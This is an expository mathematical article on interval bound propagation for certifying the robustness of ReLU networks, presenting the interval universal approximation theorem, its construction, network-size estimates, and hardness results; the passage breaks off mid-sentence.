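# Universal approximation and fundamental limits for interval-certifiable neural networks

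## Interval bounds and certified networks

Interval bound propagation (IBP), also known as interval analysis, computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's output when each input may vary within a known range. It starts from a lower and an upper bound for each input and works through the network layer by layer, computing bounds for every neuron from the bounds of the neurons that feed it. Researchers use the output bounds to prove that a classifier keeps its answer when someone slightly alters an image, and also during training, to produce networks for which such proofs succeed. The method takes little computation, and its bounds contain every value the network can output for inputs in the range. The bounds are often far too wide, though, and a body of theory examines how much of that excess width a well-chosen network can avoid.

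### ReLU networks and robustness

The theory mostly concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every coordinate. The ReLU, R(x) = max(0, x), replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the output layer usually has no ReLU. Since every step is continuous and piecewise linear, the network computes a continuous piecewise linear (CPWL) function, whose graph consists of flat pieces that join without jumps. A classifier with many labels has one output per label and predicts the label with the largest output. With two labels, a single output is enough, and its sign gives the label.

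Small, deliberate changes to an input can make an accurate classifier change its answer. These changes are usually limited to a box, a set of inputs in which each coordinate ranges over its own closed interval. The box of perturbation radius ε around an input x contains every point whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. This box is also called a ball in the l-infinity norm. A network is robust at x if it gives the correct label to every point in the box. For images with brightness from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to become brighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others.

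The obvious test is to attack the network, and the standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts somewhere in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. If it finds a misclassified point, the network is not robust on that box. If it finds none, the network may still not be robust, because the search visits only a tiny part of the box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small convolutional network and an image of a handwritten eight. At ε = 0.1, 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts found no misclassified point, but an exhaustive search of the same box found one that the network labels as a two.

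Certification proves a lower bound, over the whole box, on the network's margin, which is the correct label's output minus the largest other output. If the bound is positive, the network is robust at x against every attack in the box. If it is zero or negative, the network may or may not be robust. An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest margin in the box, while a certificate gives a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that the best current methods of certified training combine attacks with certificates, using IBP for the certificates.

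Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at radius ε. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. The share on which the network is robust lies between the two, which can be far apart. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against PGD attacks at ε = 0.1. It classified 99.47% of test images correctly, and 98.97% under a strong attack, yet its certified accuracy was about zero because the verifier, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. The network may well be robust on most of the images, but this is unproven.

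With enough time, a complete verifier decides every robustness question about a network correctly. However, the problem is NP-hard, as Melis and colleagues note, and complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers are faster but are not guaranteed to give an answer. Most of them use a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's behaviour on the box with a larger convex set that is easier to bound. Their proofs of robustness are valid, but they can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. IBP is the loosest relaxation in common use, but it needs very little computation, which Gowal and colleagues put at about two ordinary passes through the network.

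### The interval rules and their soundness

IBP needs only a handful of rules, which Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, and Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, state in nearly the same form:

- Constants: the number c becomes the interval [c, c].
- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
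- Scaling: λ[a, b] = [λa, λb] if λ ≥ 0, and [λb, λa] if λ < 0.
- ReLU: R([a, b]) = [R(a), R(b)], because R never decreases.

Subtracting an interval means scaling it by −1 and adding the result: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. Applying the rules in the order a network n computes, starting from a box B, gives an interval for the output, written n#(B).

The intervals for a whole layer are conveniently stored as a vector μ of midpoints and a vector r of half-widths. A layer with weights W and biases b maps μ to Wμ + b and r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on the two endpoints of each interval. Because |W| has no negative entries, uncertainty from different neurons never cancels.

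Mao and colleagues give a small example, the network 2 − R(x₁ + x₂), where R is the ReLU function and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU in [0, 2], and the output in 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2]. The output is therefore non-negative at every point in the input square.

The bounds are sound, meaning that n#(B) contains n(x) for every x in the box B. The proof is by induction over the network's operations. The coordinates of x lie in the input intervals, and each rule ensures that if an operation's inputs lie in their intervals, its output lies in the resulting interval. For addition, s in [a, b] and t in [c, d] give a + c ≤ s + t ≤ b + d. Scaling either preserves order or reverses it, and the rule swaps the endpoints in the second case. R preserves order. By induction, the value of every neuron on x lies in its interval, including the output n(x).

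The same induction shows that the interval for a single point x is the value n(x), and that if a box B lies inside B′, then n#(B) lies inside n#(B′). All of this assumes exact real arithmetic. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), who implement IBP inside the proof assistant Lean in *TorchLean*, stress that computers round, so soundness over the real numbers does not automatically carry over to the program that runs.

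### Where the precision goes

Each rule gives exact bounds when its inputs vary independently. For example, a + c and b + d are then the true extremes of s + t. The bounds can be too wide when s and t depend on the same input. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but the rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Reaching the lower end, −1, would require the first x to be 0 and the second to be 1.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, build networks from elementary steps that show where interval analysis loses precision. One step copies a value, sending x to (x, x). For x in [0, 1], the true set of pairs is the diagonal of the unit square, but the smallest box containing it is the whole square. Interval analysis therefore includes the corner (0, 1), where subtraction gives −1, although the true difference is always 0. Ordinary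 networks copy constantly, since each neuron feeds many neurons in the next layer and their outputs are combined again in later layers. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same effect for deep networks in general, where IBP admits combinations of neuron values that are possible singly but not jointly, and the boxes grow more conservative with depth.

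Copying a value does not loosen the bounds when all the copies push the output in the same direction. If every weight is non-negative, a layer maps the interval [l, u] to [Wl + b, Wu + b], which are its values at the two ends of the interval. This formula appears in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026). With ReLUs between such layers, the final lower and upper bounds are the network's values at the lowest and highest corners of the box, so both are exact. However, such a network can only compute functions that never decrease in any input.

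### Two networks for one function

Let f be the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two small networks compute it:

h1(x) = 1 − R(x) + R(x − 1)

h2(x) = R(1 − R(x))

The networks h1 and h2 are equal for every real x. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs in h1 give 0, so h1(x) = 1, and h2(x) = R(1) = 1. Between 0 and 1, both networks give 1 − x. For x ≥ 1, h1(x) = 1 − x + (x − 1) = 0, and h2(x) = R(1 − x) = 0 because 1 − x is not positive.

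On the box [0, 2] the true range of f is [0, 1]. Interval analysis proceeds as follows.

| Step in h1 | Interval | Step in h2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(x) | [0, 2] | R(x) | [0, 2] |
| x − 1 | [−1, 1] | 1 − R(x) | [−1, 1] |
| R(x − 1) | [0, 1] | R(1 − R(x)) | [0, 1] |
| 1 − R(x) + R(x − 1) | [−1, 2] | | |

The interval bounds are exact for h2 but three times too wide for h1. The upper end for h1, 2, requires R(x) = 0 and R(x − 1) = 1, so x would have to be 0 and 2 at the same time. The lower end, −1, requires R(x) = 2 and R(x − 1) = 0, which is also impossible.

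We can turn h1 and h2 into classifiers by adding 1/2 to each output and treating a positive result as "yes". Both classifiers then output "yes" everywhere, so both are robust at x = 1 with ε = 1. Interval analysis gives the bounds [−1/2, 5/2] for the classifier built on h1 and [1/2, 3/2] for the one built on h2. It certifies only the second, because only that lower bound is positive.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev use the same f with a different pair of networks, one of which gets the interval [0, 3/2] on the box [0, 1]. The interval bound for h1 is exact on that box because R(x − 1) is 0 there, but a good bound on one box is not evidence of good bounds on others.

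Nesting the ReLUs in h2 keeps its interval bounds tight. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain how this works for a rising step. With two ReLUs in sequence, the inner one cuts off everything beyond one end of the range and the outer one cuts off everything beyond the other. In h2, the inner ReLU keeps 1 − R(x) from exceeding 1, and the outer one removes whatever falls below 0. Also, x appears in the formula only once, so the interval rules can't treat copies of x as if they varied independently. On any interval [a, b] the rules give [f(b), f(a)], which is the exact range because f never rises.

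Precision is therefore a property of the network, not of the function it computes, and it can be made arbitrarily bad. For example, adding cR(x) − cR(x) to h2 takes two extra neurons and changes no output, but with c = 100 the interval on [0, 2] becomes [−200, 201]. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP bounds are loose for arbitrary networks but much tighter for networks trained with those bounds in the objective.

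### What the classical approximation theorem leaves open

That neural networks can represent almost anything is an old result. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous S-shaped activation approximate any continuous function on the unit cube. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found the exact condition on the activation σ, assuming only that it is locally bounded and piecewise continuous. For every continuous f, every closed and bounded set K and every δ > 0 there is a network

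N(x) = β₁σ(w₁·x − θ₁) + … + βₖσ(wₖ·x − θₖ)

with |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for all x in K, if and only if σ is not a polynomial. The ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem covers it.

The classical theorem controls the network's value at each point, but it leaves the weights and the arrangement of the sums free, and interval bounds depend on both. The network h1 has one hidden layer and reproduces f exactly, yet its interval bounds on [0, 2] are poor. Baader, Mirman and Vechev point out that the classical theorem would be sufficient with a complete verifier. If f keeps the right sign on a box by a margin of more than δ, then N has the right sign there too, and a complete verifier will eventually prove it. The theorem does not guarantee a proof that takes little computation.

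Two definitions state the missing property. Write l and u for the minimum and maximum of f on a box B.

- The interval analysis of a network n that computes f is precise (or exact) if n#(B) = [l, u] for every box B in the domain.
- A network n is a δ-interval approximation of f if, for every box B in the domain, [l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]. Both computed ends then lie within δ of the true ones.

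If B is a single point, the second definition reduces to the classical notion, |n(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ. If the network has this accuracy at every point, the left-hand inclusion holds on every box. By soundness, n#(B) contains the network's values at the points where f reaches l and u, and these values are at most l + δ and at least u − δ, respectively. The difficulty is in satisfying the right-hand inclusion, which stops the interval from being too wide. The analysis of h2 is precise, but on the domain [0, 2], h1 is a δ-interval approximation only for δ ≥ 1, which is useless for a function whose values range from 0 to 1.

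A certificate needs a small δ. If f is at least m > 0 on the box around an input and δ < m, then the lower end of n#(B) is at least m − δ > 0, so interval analysis alone proves the label. When Baader, Mirman and Vechev studied whether such networks exist, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 32.04% at ε = 8/255, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of unaltered images correctly. Poor training might explain the gap, or there might be no accurate networks with good interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved that every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain has a δ-interval approximation by a ReLU network, for every δ > 0. Mirman and colleagues then proved that δ = 0 is impossible even for a function on the line with a single bump.

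## Building a network whose interval bounds are nearly exact

Baader and colleagues published their theorem at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set Γ in m-dimensional space, and every δ > 0, the theorem guarantees a ReLU network n that is a δ-interval approximation of f. On every box B in Γ, this means

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

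where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. The network may depend on f and δ but not on B, so one network must have good bounds on every box at once, from single points up to the largest boxes that fit in Γ.

The left-hand inclusion stops the interval from being too narrow. Suppose f takes every value from 0 to 1 on some box. A network that outputs 1/2 everywhere does not depend on f, but it satisfies the right-hand inclusion on that box because its interval [1/2, 1/2] lies inside [−δ, 1 + δ]. The left-hand inclusion excludes this network whenever δ < 1/2. The inner interval is [l + δ, u − δ] rather than [l, u] because n only approximates f. By soundness, n#(B) contains the values of n on B, but those values may stop up to δ short of l or u.

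It is enough to prove the right-hand inclusion on every box, including single points, because accuracy at single points guarantees the left-hand inclusion. The right-hand inclusion on every box also ensures that the lower end of n#(B) is within δ of l and the upper end is within δ of u, even on boxes so small that [l + δ, u − δ] is empty. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, write the condition directly in this form, with one inequality for the minimums and one for the maximums.

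### Why a fine grid is not enough

A standard way to approximate a function f on a line uses hat functions. The hat for each grid point equals 1 there and falls linearly to 0 at the two neighbouring grid points. Multiplying each hat by the value of f at its grid point and adding the results gives a function that equals f on the grid and is linear between grid points.

For f(x) = x on [0, 4] with grid points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weighted sum of hats is exactly x. On the box [0, 4], however, every hat takes the values 0 and 1, so any sound interval for it contains [0, 1]. Adding the five intervals with weights 0 to 4 gives an interval that contains [0, 10], while the true range is [0, 4]. With a grid spacing of 1/10, the resulting interval contains [0, 82]. For a curved function, a finer grid improves the accuracy at each point but makes the interval bounds on large boxes worse.

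Wang and colleagues describe this as the main difference between approximating values and approximating ranges. To approximate values, it is enough to divide the input domain into small cells and approximate f closely on each. But a box may cover many cells, and the errors from all of them add up. Baader and colleagues solved this by dividing the range of f as well.

### Slices and grid boxes

Assume for now that Γ is a closed box. Let h = δ/2, let ξ₀ be the minimum of f on Γ, and let ξₖ = ξ₀ + kh. Choose N so that ξ_N is the maximum of f, reducing δ slightly if the range is not a whole number of steps. Slice k is the part of f between the heights ξₖ and ξₖ₊₁:

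- fₖ(x) = 0 if f(x) ≤ ξₖ,
- fₖ(x) = f(x) − ξₖ if f(x) lies between ξₖ and ξₖ₊₁,
- fₖ(x) = h if f(x) ≥ ξₖ₊₁.

The sum of ξ₀ and all N slices is f. For example, if f(x) = ξ₀ + 2.3h, then at x slices 0 and 1 each equal h, slice 2 equals 0.3h, and the rest are zero.

The construction gives each slice a network nₖ with outputs between 0 and 1, and the whole network is

n(x) = ξ₀ + h(n₀(x) + n₁(x) + … + n_{N−1}(x)).

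The network nₖ only has to be 1 where f is well above its slice and 0 where f is well below it. In between, it can take any value from 0 to 1, and the error is at most the height of the slice.

The next step is to choose a grid on the input domain. Since f is continuous on a closed and bounded set, it is uniformly continuous, so there is a whole number M such that f(x) and f(y) differ by at most h whenever each coordinate of x differs from that of y by at most 1/M. The grid consists of the points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/M. A grid box is a box whose corners are grid points, and it can be one cell wide, many cells wide, or flat.

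For each box B on which f is at least ξₖ₊₂, we add the smallest grid box containing B to the collection for slice k. Every point of this grid box is within 1/M of a point of B in each coordinate, so f is at least ξₖ₊₂ − h = ξₖ₊₁ on the whole grid box. There are infinitely many boxes B, but the collection is finite because Γ contains only finitely many grid boxes.

### A bump with clean interval bounds

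Each collected grid box gets a bump, a small two-component network that equals 1 on the box and falls to 0 a short distance outside it.

The first is the clip C(z) = 1 − R(1 − z), which equals z if z ≤ 1 and 1 otherwise. Its interval bounds are exact because C never decreases and z appears in the formula only once.

The second is a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

Min(x, y) = ½[R(x + y) − R(−x − y) − R(x − y) − R(y − x)].

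The first two terms add up to x + y, and the last two subtract |x − y|, so half of the result is the smaller of x and y. Interval analysis of Min is not exact. Suppose x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. The first two terms give the interval [a + c, b + d], which is exact for x + y. The other two terms subtract ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so they cannot raise the upper end. The upper end for Min is therefore at most (b + d)/2, the mean of the two upper ends, but it can still be too high. With x in [−2, −1] and y in [−3, 1], the smaller number is at most −1, but the computed upper end is 0. The lower end can also be too low. Two inputs in [0, 1] give [−1, 1], although the smaller number is at least 0.

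To find the smallest of many numbers, the network takes the minimum of each pair, then repeats this on the results until one number is left. For 2m numbers this takes J = ⌈log₂(2m)⌉ rounds.

Let G be a grid box with sides [s₁, t₁], …, [sₘ, tₘ], and let ℓ = 2^(J+1). The bump for G is

φ(x) = R(the smallest, over all coordinates i, of C(Mℓ(xᵢ − sᵢ) + 1) and C(Mℓ(tᵢ − xᵢ) + 1)).

Each coordinate has two clipped ramps. The first equals 1 for xᵢ ≥ sᵢ and falls steeply to the left of sᵢ, and the second does the same to the right of tᵢ. At a distance of 1/M outside the box, a ramp has already fallen to 1 − ℓ. Write G⁺ for the box G widened by 1/M on every side. For every box B:

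- φ#(B) lies in [0, 1];
- φ#(B) = [1, 1] if B lies inside G;
- φ#(B) = [0, 0] if B does not meet G⁺.

The proof of the first claim uses only the rule about upper ends. The clips keep the upper end of every ramp at or below 1, so the mean of these upper ends is also at most 1. The outer ReLU raises any negative lower end to 0.

If B lies inside G, the argument of every clip is at least 1 on all of B, so every ramp gets the interval [1, 1]. The remaining steps operate on single numbers, where interval analysis is exact, so the result is [1, 1].

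If B does not meet G⁺, the sides of the two boxes do not overlap in some coordinate, because boxes whose sides overlap in every coordinate share a point. In that coordinate, one of the ramps stays below 1 − ℓ on all of B, so its upper end is more than ℓ below 1. All other upper ends are at most 1. Each round of pairwise minimums replaces each pair of upper ends with a value no greater than their mean, so the distance below 1 is at worst halved. After J rounds it is still at least ℓ/2^J = 2, so the upper end is at most −1 and the outer ReLU turns the interval into [0, 0].

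This is why the ramps have to be so steep. With ℓ = 1, the bump would still correctly equal 0 outside G⁺, but its upper bound on a box just outside G⁺ could be as high as 1 − 2^(−J). For an image with 784 pixels, J = 11 and that bound is almost 1, so the construction uses ℓ = 4,096.

The clips on the ramps are also necessary. For example, suppose there are two inputs, M = 1 and G = [0, 1] × [0, 1], so that ℓ = 8, and let B = [3, 4] × [−10, 10]. The bump is 0 on all of B, which is well away from G. With the clips, the ramp that measures how far x₁ lies beyond G has the interval [−23, −15], and the other ramps have upper end 1. The final minimum then has upper end −7, which the outer ReLU turns into 0. Without the clips, the two ramps for x₂ have upper ends 81 and 89, and the final minimum has upper end 37, so the bump gets the interval [0, 37].

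Wang and colleagues build their bump without a minimum network, by summing one indicator per coordinate and checking whether the total is high enough. This takes 4m + 2 ReLUs instead of 10m − 3 and simplifies the analysis.

### From bumps to slices

The network for slice k adds the bumps of all the grid boxes collected for it and clips the total:

nₖ(x) = C(sum of φ_G(x) over the collected boxes G).

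If the collection is empty, nₖ is 0 everywhere. For every box B in Γ:

- nₖ#(B) lies in [0, 1];
- nₖ#(B) = [1, 1] if f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ on B;
- nₖ#(B) = [0, 0] if f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ on B.

The first claim holds because the lower end of every bump's interval is at least 0 and the clip keeps the total at or below 1. For the second, suppose f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ on B. Then the collection includes the smallest grid box that contains B, and that box's bump has the interval [1, 1] on B. The other bumps have intervals in [0, 1], so they cannot lower the total, and clipping it gives exactly [1, 1].

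For the third claim, suppose f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ on B. We have f ≥ ξₖ₊₁ on every collected grid box G, so f ≥ ξₖ on the part of G⁺ inside Γ, by the choice of M. Therefore B meets no G⁺, so every bump has the interval [0, 0], and so does their sum.

A small example shows why the sum needs its own clip. Let the domain be [0, 4] with M = 1, and suppose f is above ξₖ₊₂ everywhere. The collection then contains all 15 grid boxes with whole-number ends from 0 to 4, including single points, and nine of them contain the point 2. Without the clip, the bumps would sum to 9 at x = 2, where the slice should contribute 1, so the network would be wrong even as an ordinary approximation of f.

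The same example explains why the collection must include grid boxes of every size. With only the four cells [0, 1], [1, 2], [2, 3] and [3, 4], the sum of the bumps is at least 1 at every point of [0, 2], because at least one bump is 1 there. But each bump is 0 somewhere in [0, 2], so interval analysis gives each bump, and therefore the sum, a lower bound of 0. Adding the bump for the grid box [0, 2] solves this, because its interval is [1, 1], which raises the lower bound of the sum to at least 1.

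### Why the errors do not add up

Let B be any box in Γ, with l between ξₚ and ξₚ₊₁ and u between ξ_q and ξ_{q+1}. For each slice k ≤ p − 2, we have f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ on all of B, so the slice's network has the interval [1, 1]. For each slice k ≥ q + 2, we have f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ on all of B, so its network has the interval [0, 0]. The remaining slices, from p − 1 to q + 1, have intervals inside [0, 1].

The lower end of n#(B) is therefore at least ξ₀ + (p − 1)h = ξₚ₋₁. Since l ≤ ξₚ₊₁, this end is at least l − 2h = l − δ. Similarly, the upper end is at most ξ_{q+2}, which is at most u + 2h = u + δ. Near the bottom or top of the range, some of these slices do not exist, which only improves the bounds. This proves the right-hand inclusion, and the left-hand one follows from it.

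There may be a huge number of slices between p − 1 and q + 1, and each may have the full interval [0, 1]. But for slices p + 2 to q − 2 that interval is exact, and so is the sum of their intervals, because these slice networks are all 0 at the point of B where f = l and all 1 at the point where f = u. Hat functions fail here because they peak at different points, and the interval rules add the peaks as if they occurred together.

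Only slices p − 1 and p can push the lower end below l, and only slices q and q + 1 can push the upper end above u. Each adds at most h, so setting h = δ/2 keeps the error at each end within δ.

Two cases of the theorem remain. If Γ is closed and bounded but not a box, the Tietze extension theorem extends f to a continuous function on a box containing Γ, and the construction applies to the extended function. If f has several outputs, each output gets its own network.

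Baader and colleagues also note that the result holds for more precise convex relaxations. If another sound method gives an interval for n that lies inside n#(B), that interval satisfies the right-hand inclusion. It also satisfies the left-hand one because it contains the values of n on B. Perturbations that are not boxes, such as balls in other norms, can be covered with boxes.

### A cubic with five slices

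Baader and colleagues illustrate the construction with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2]. The function falls from 2 at x = −2 to −2 at x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 1, and falls back to −2 at x = 2. Its range has length 4, so each of the five slices has height 4/5, and δ = 8/5. The slice boundaries are −2, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2. A grid spacing of 1/11 is fine enough, since f changes by less than 0.77 over that distance.

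The table shows the five slice networks on two boxes. The true range of f is [−2, 2] on [−1, 1] and [0, 1.375] on [0, 1/2].

| Slice k | Heights covered | f must reach | nₖ# on [−1, 1] | nₖ# on [0, 1/2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to −1.2 | −0.4 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 1 | −1.2 to −0.4 | 0.4 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 1.2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
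| 4 | 1.2 to 2 | 2.8 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Output n# | | | [−2, 1.2] | [−1.2, 0.4] |

The third column gives ξₖ₊₂, the height that f must reach everywhere on a box for the box to count for slice k. For slice 4 the height is 2.8, which f never reaches, so the slice has no bumps and its network is always 0. For slice 3 it is 2, which f reaches only at x = −2 and x = 1.

On [−1, 1], the first four networks are all 0 at x = −1 and all 1 at x = 1, so each has the interval [0, 1]. The output interval is −2 + 0.8 × [0, 4] = [−2, 6/5], as in the paper. Its lower end equals the minimum of f, and its upper end is 4/5 below the maximum. The theorem allows an error of 8/5 at each end, so the interval had to contain [−2/5, 2/5] and lie inside [−18/5, 18/5]. The interval does not contain the full range of f, but it is sound for n because its ends are the exact minimum and maximum of n on this box. All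 of the error therefore comes from the difference between n and f.

On [0, 1/2], the function is above −0.4, so slice 0 has the interval [1, 1]. Slices 1 and 2 are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1/2. Slice 3 contributes nothing because the points x = −2 and x = 1 are far away. The output interval is −2 + 0.8 × [1, 3] = [−1.2, 0.4], which is 1.2 too low at the lower end and 0.975 too low at the upper end. Using 40 slices of height 0.1 instead of five, with a finer grid to match, would reduce the error to at most 0.2 on every box.

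### Existence without a training method

The function f can be a trained ReLU network, since ReLU networks are continuous. Baader and colleagues conclude that for any trained network there is another, about as accurate, that interval analysis certifies about as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. With two labels and a single output, interval analysis certifies n on every box where a complete verifier proves that the trained network's output stays more than δ away from 0. δ can be as small as desired, and for a finite test set it can be small enough that no certificates are lost.

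Hwang and colleagues also read the theorem as proof that provably robust networks do not suffer a fundamental loss of expressive power. *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, accepts that interval-certified networks are universal but concludes that they are still less expressive than ordinary ones. The three researchers who proved the theorem became more cautious. In their 2021 paper on the limits of interval arithmetic, Mirman and colleagues wrote that the search for networks that are easy to analyse "might not be futile", but that the existence results fail to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, and even contradict it. "Contradict" is too strong, because a network can exist without training being able to find it, and the theorem does not limit the network's size.

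Baader and colleagues state that their theorem does not come with a training method. They left open how large the network has to be and how hard it is to find with standard optimisation. The construction is of little practical help because it requires information that is hard to compute. To collect the grid boxes for a slice, one must already know on which boxes f stays above a given height. If f is a trained network, this is the same problem a complete verifier has to solve, and the construction requires solving it for every grid box in the domain.

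## How large such networks are and how hard they are to find

Baader and colleagues left open how large their network has to be, but their construction is explicit enough to count its neurons. A well-behaved function of one variable needs at most tens of thousands of ReLUs. A function of an image's pixels needs more than any computer could store. Much of this size comes from the number of inputs and would arise even without requiring good interval bounds. That requirement makes networks harder to find and also adds to their size, exponentially for some functions.

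### Counting the neurons

A bump for one grid box in m dimensions has 2m clipped ramps with one ReLU each. Finding the smallest of 2m numbers takes 2m − 1 pairwise minimums with four ReLUs each, and the outer ReLU adds one more. The bump therefore has

4(2m − 1) + 2m + 1 = 10m − 3

Baader and colleagues give the number of ReLUs in their bump as 1 + 2(2m − 1) + 2m. This allows only two ReLUs per minimum, but the minimum network in the same paper has four. Wang and colleagues give the correct count and also construct a smaller bump. It has 2m + 1 ramps of the form R(1 − R(−z)), two per coordinate and one for the total. Each ramp uses two ReLUs, so the bump uses 4m + 2.

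For an example, take a function f on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant 1, which here means that f changes by at most t when no coordinate changes by more than t. Let its range have length 1, and let δ = 0.1. The slices have height 0.05, so there are 20 of them, and a grid spacing of 1/20 is fine enough. Each side of a grid box runs between two of the 21 grid points on an axis, possibly the same one twice, which leaves 21 × 22/2 = 231 choices. There are 231^m grid boxes, and at worst every slice uses all of them. With one clip per slice, the network has at most

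20 × (231^m × (10m − 3) + 1)

ReLUs. The third column of the table gives this bound.

| Inputs m | Grid boxes | All boxes in every slice | Largest boxes only | Ordinary network of hats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 32,360 | 2,960 | 99 |
| 2 | 53,361 | 18.1 million | 1.6 million | 2,057 |
| 3 | 12.3 million | 6.7 billion | 605 million | 33,275 |
| 784 | 10^1853 | 10^1858 | 10^1857 | 10^820 |

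The last row is for a 28 × 28 image. Wang and colleagues' smaller bump reduces the figure for two inputs from 18.1 million to 10.7 million, and the figure for many inputs by a factor of about 2.5.

Many of these bumps are unnecessary, because if one grid box lies inside another in the same slice, the larger box's bump already has the interval [1, 1] on everything inside the smaller one. Slice k needs only the grid boxes on which f is at least ξₖ₊₁ and which no larger such box contains. Two of these boxes with the same sides in the first m − 1 coordinates cannot overlap, because their union would be a larger box on which f is at least ξₖ₊₁. So at most 21 of them can share those sides, instead of the 231 in the crude count, and the bound falls by a factor of 11. Simple functions need far fewer bumps. For f(x) = x on [0, 1], each slice needs only one, and the whole network has 160 ReLUs.

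Adding neurons does not help every architecture. With one hidden layer, some datasets defeat interval certification at any size, as Mirman and colleagues proved.

### The part of the cost that comes from dimension

The last column of the table is for an ordinary network that only has to be within 0.1 of f at each point. It uses hats on a grid with spacing 1/10. With z = 10(x − p), the hat at grid point p is

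R(1 + min(0, z₁, …, zₘ) − max(0, z₁, …, zₘ)),

which takes 8m + 1 ReLUs if each pairwise minimum or maximum takes four. Weighted by the values of f, the 11^m hats give at each x an average of f over grid points no more than 1/10 away, so the error is at most 0.1. For one input even this is wasteful, since a piecewise linear function with five pieces is accurate enough and needs only five ReLUs.

As δ shrinks, the number of hats in the ordinary network grows like δ^(−m). The interval construction grows like δ^(−(2m+1)), because it uses bumps for pairs of grid points rather than single points, and repeats them for every slice. With two inputs (m = 2), halving δ makes the ordinary network about 4 times larger and the interval construction about 32 times larger.

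Both networks are impractically large for images, and no other design can avoid this for arbitrary functions. Divide the unit cube into 4^m cells with sides of length 1/4, and in each cell place a pyramid of height 1/8 that points either up or down. Every choice of directions gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Two different choices differ by 1/4 at the centre of some cell, so no network is within 0.1 of both. There are 2^(4^m) choices, so at least one of them needs a network whose description takes at least 4^m bits. For m = 784 this is about 10^472 bits. The argument does not use intervals, so the bound also applies to networks that are not interval-certifiable.

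A network with few neurons can still need many bits to store. According to *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026), shallow ReLU networks usually need about δ^(−m/s) parameters for functions of smoothness s, where s = 1 for Lipschitz functions. Very deep ones need only about δ^(−m/(2s)) parameters, but each parameter then needs about that many bits, so the total is still about δ^(−m/s) bits. With some other activation functions, a fixed number of neurons is enough for every δ, and all the information is stored in the digits of the weights.

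Real image classifiers are much smaller, so the functions they compute are far from arbitrary. The useful comparison is therefore between the smallest ordinary network for a function and the smallest certifiable one.

### Approximating the range of a network

Wang and colleagues study a simpler task that any interval approximation would solve. Let f be a network with m inputs in [0, 1] and an output in [0, 1], and let l and u be its minimum and maximum over the whole cube. To δ-range approximate f is to find, by any method, an interval [a, b] that contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ]. This is the condition for a δ-interval approximation, applied only to the whole cube. By their dichotomy theorem, the problem is trivial for δ ≥ 1/2 and both NP-hard and coNP-hard for every δ < 1/2.

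For δ ≥ 1/2, the answer a = b = 1/2 is correct for every network, because l and u lie between 0 and 1 and are therefore within δ of 1/2.

When the allowed error is below 1/2, the problem is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP and coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, such as whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof, such as whether a formula is true under all assignments. Many NP-hard optimisation problems become easy when an approximate answer is enough, but this one remains NP-hard for any accuracy better than a blind guess.

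### Encoding a formula as a network

The proof turns a formula into a network whose maximum shows whether the formula is satisfiable. The formulas are those of the NP-complete problem 3SAT: several clauses joined by "and", each consisting of three literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Wang and colleagues use the example

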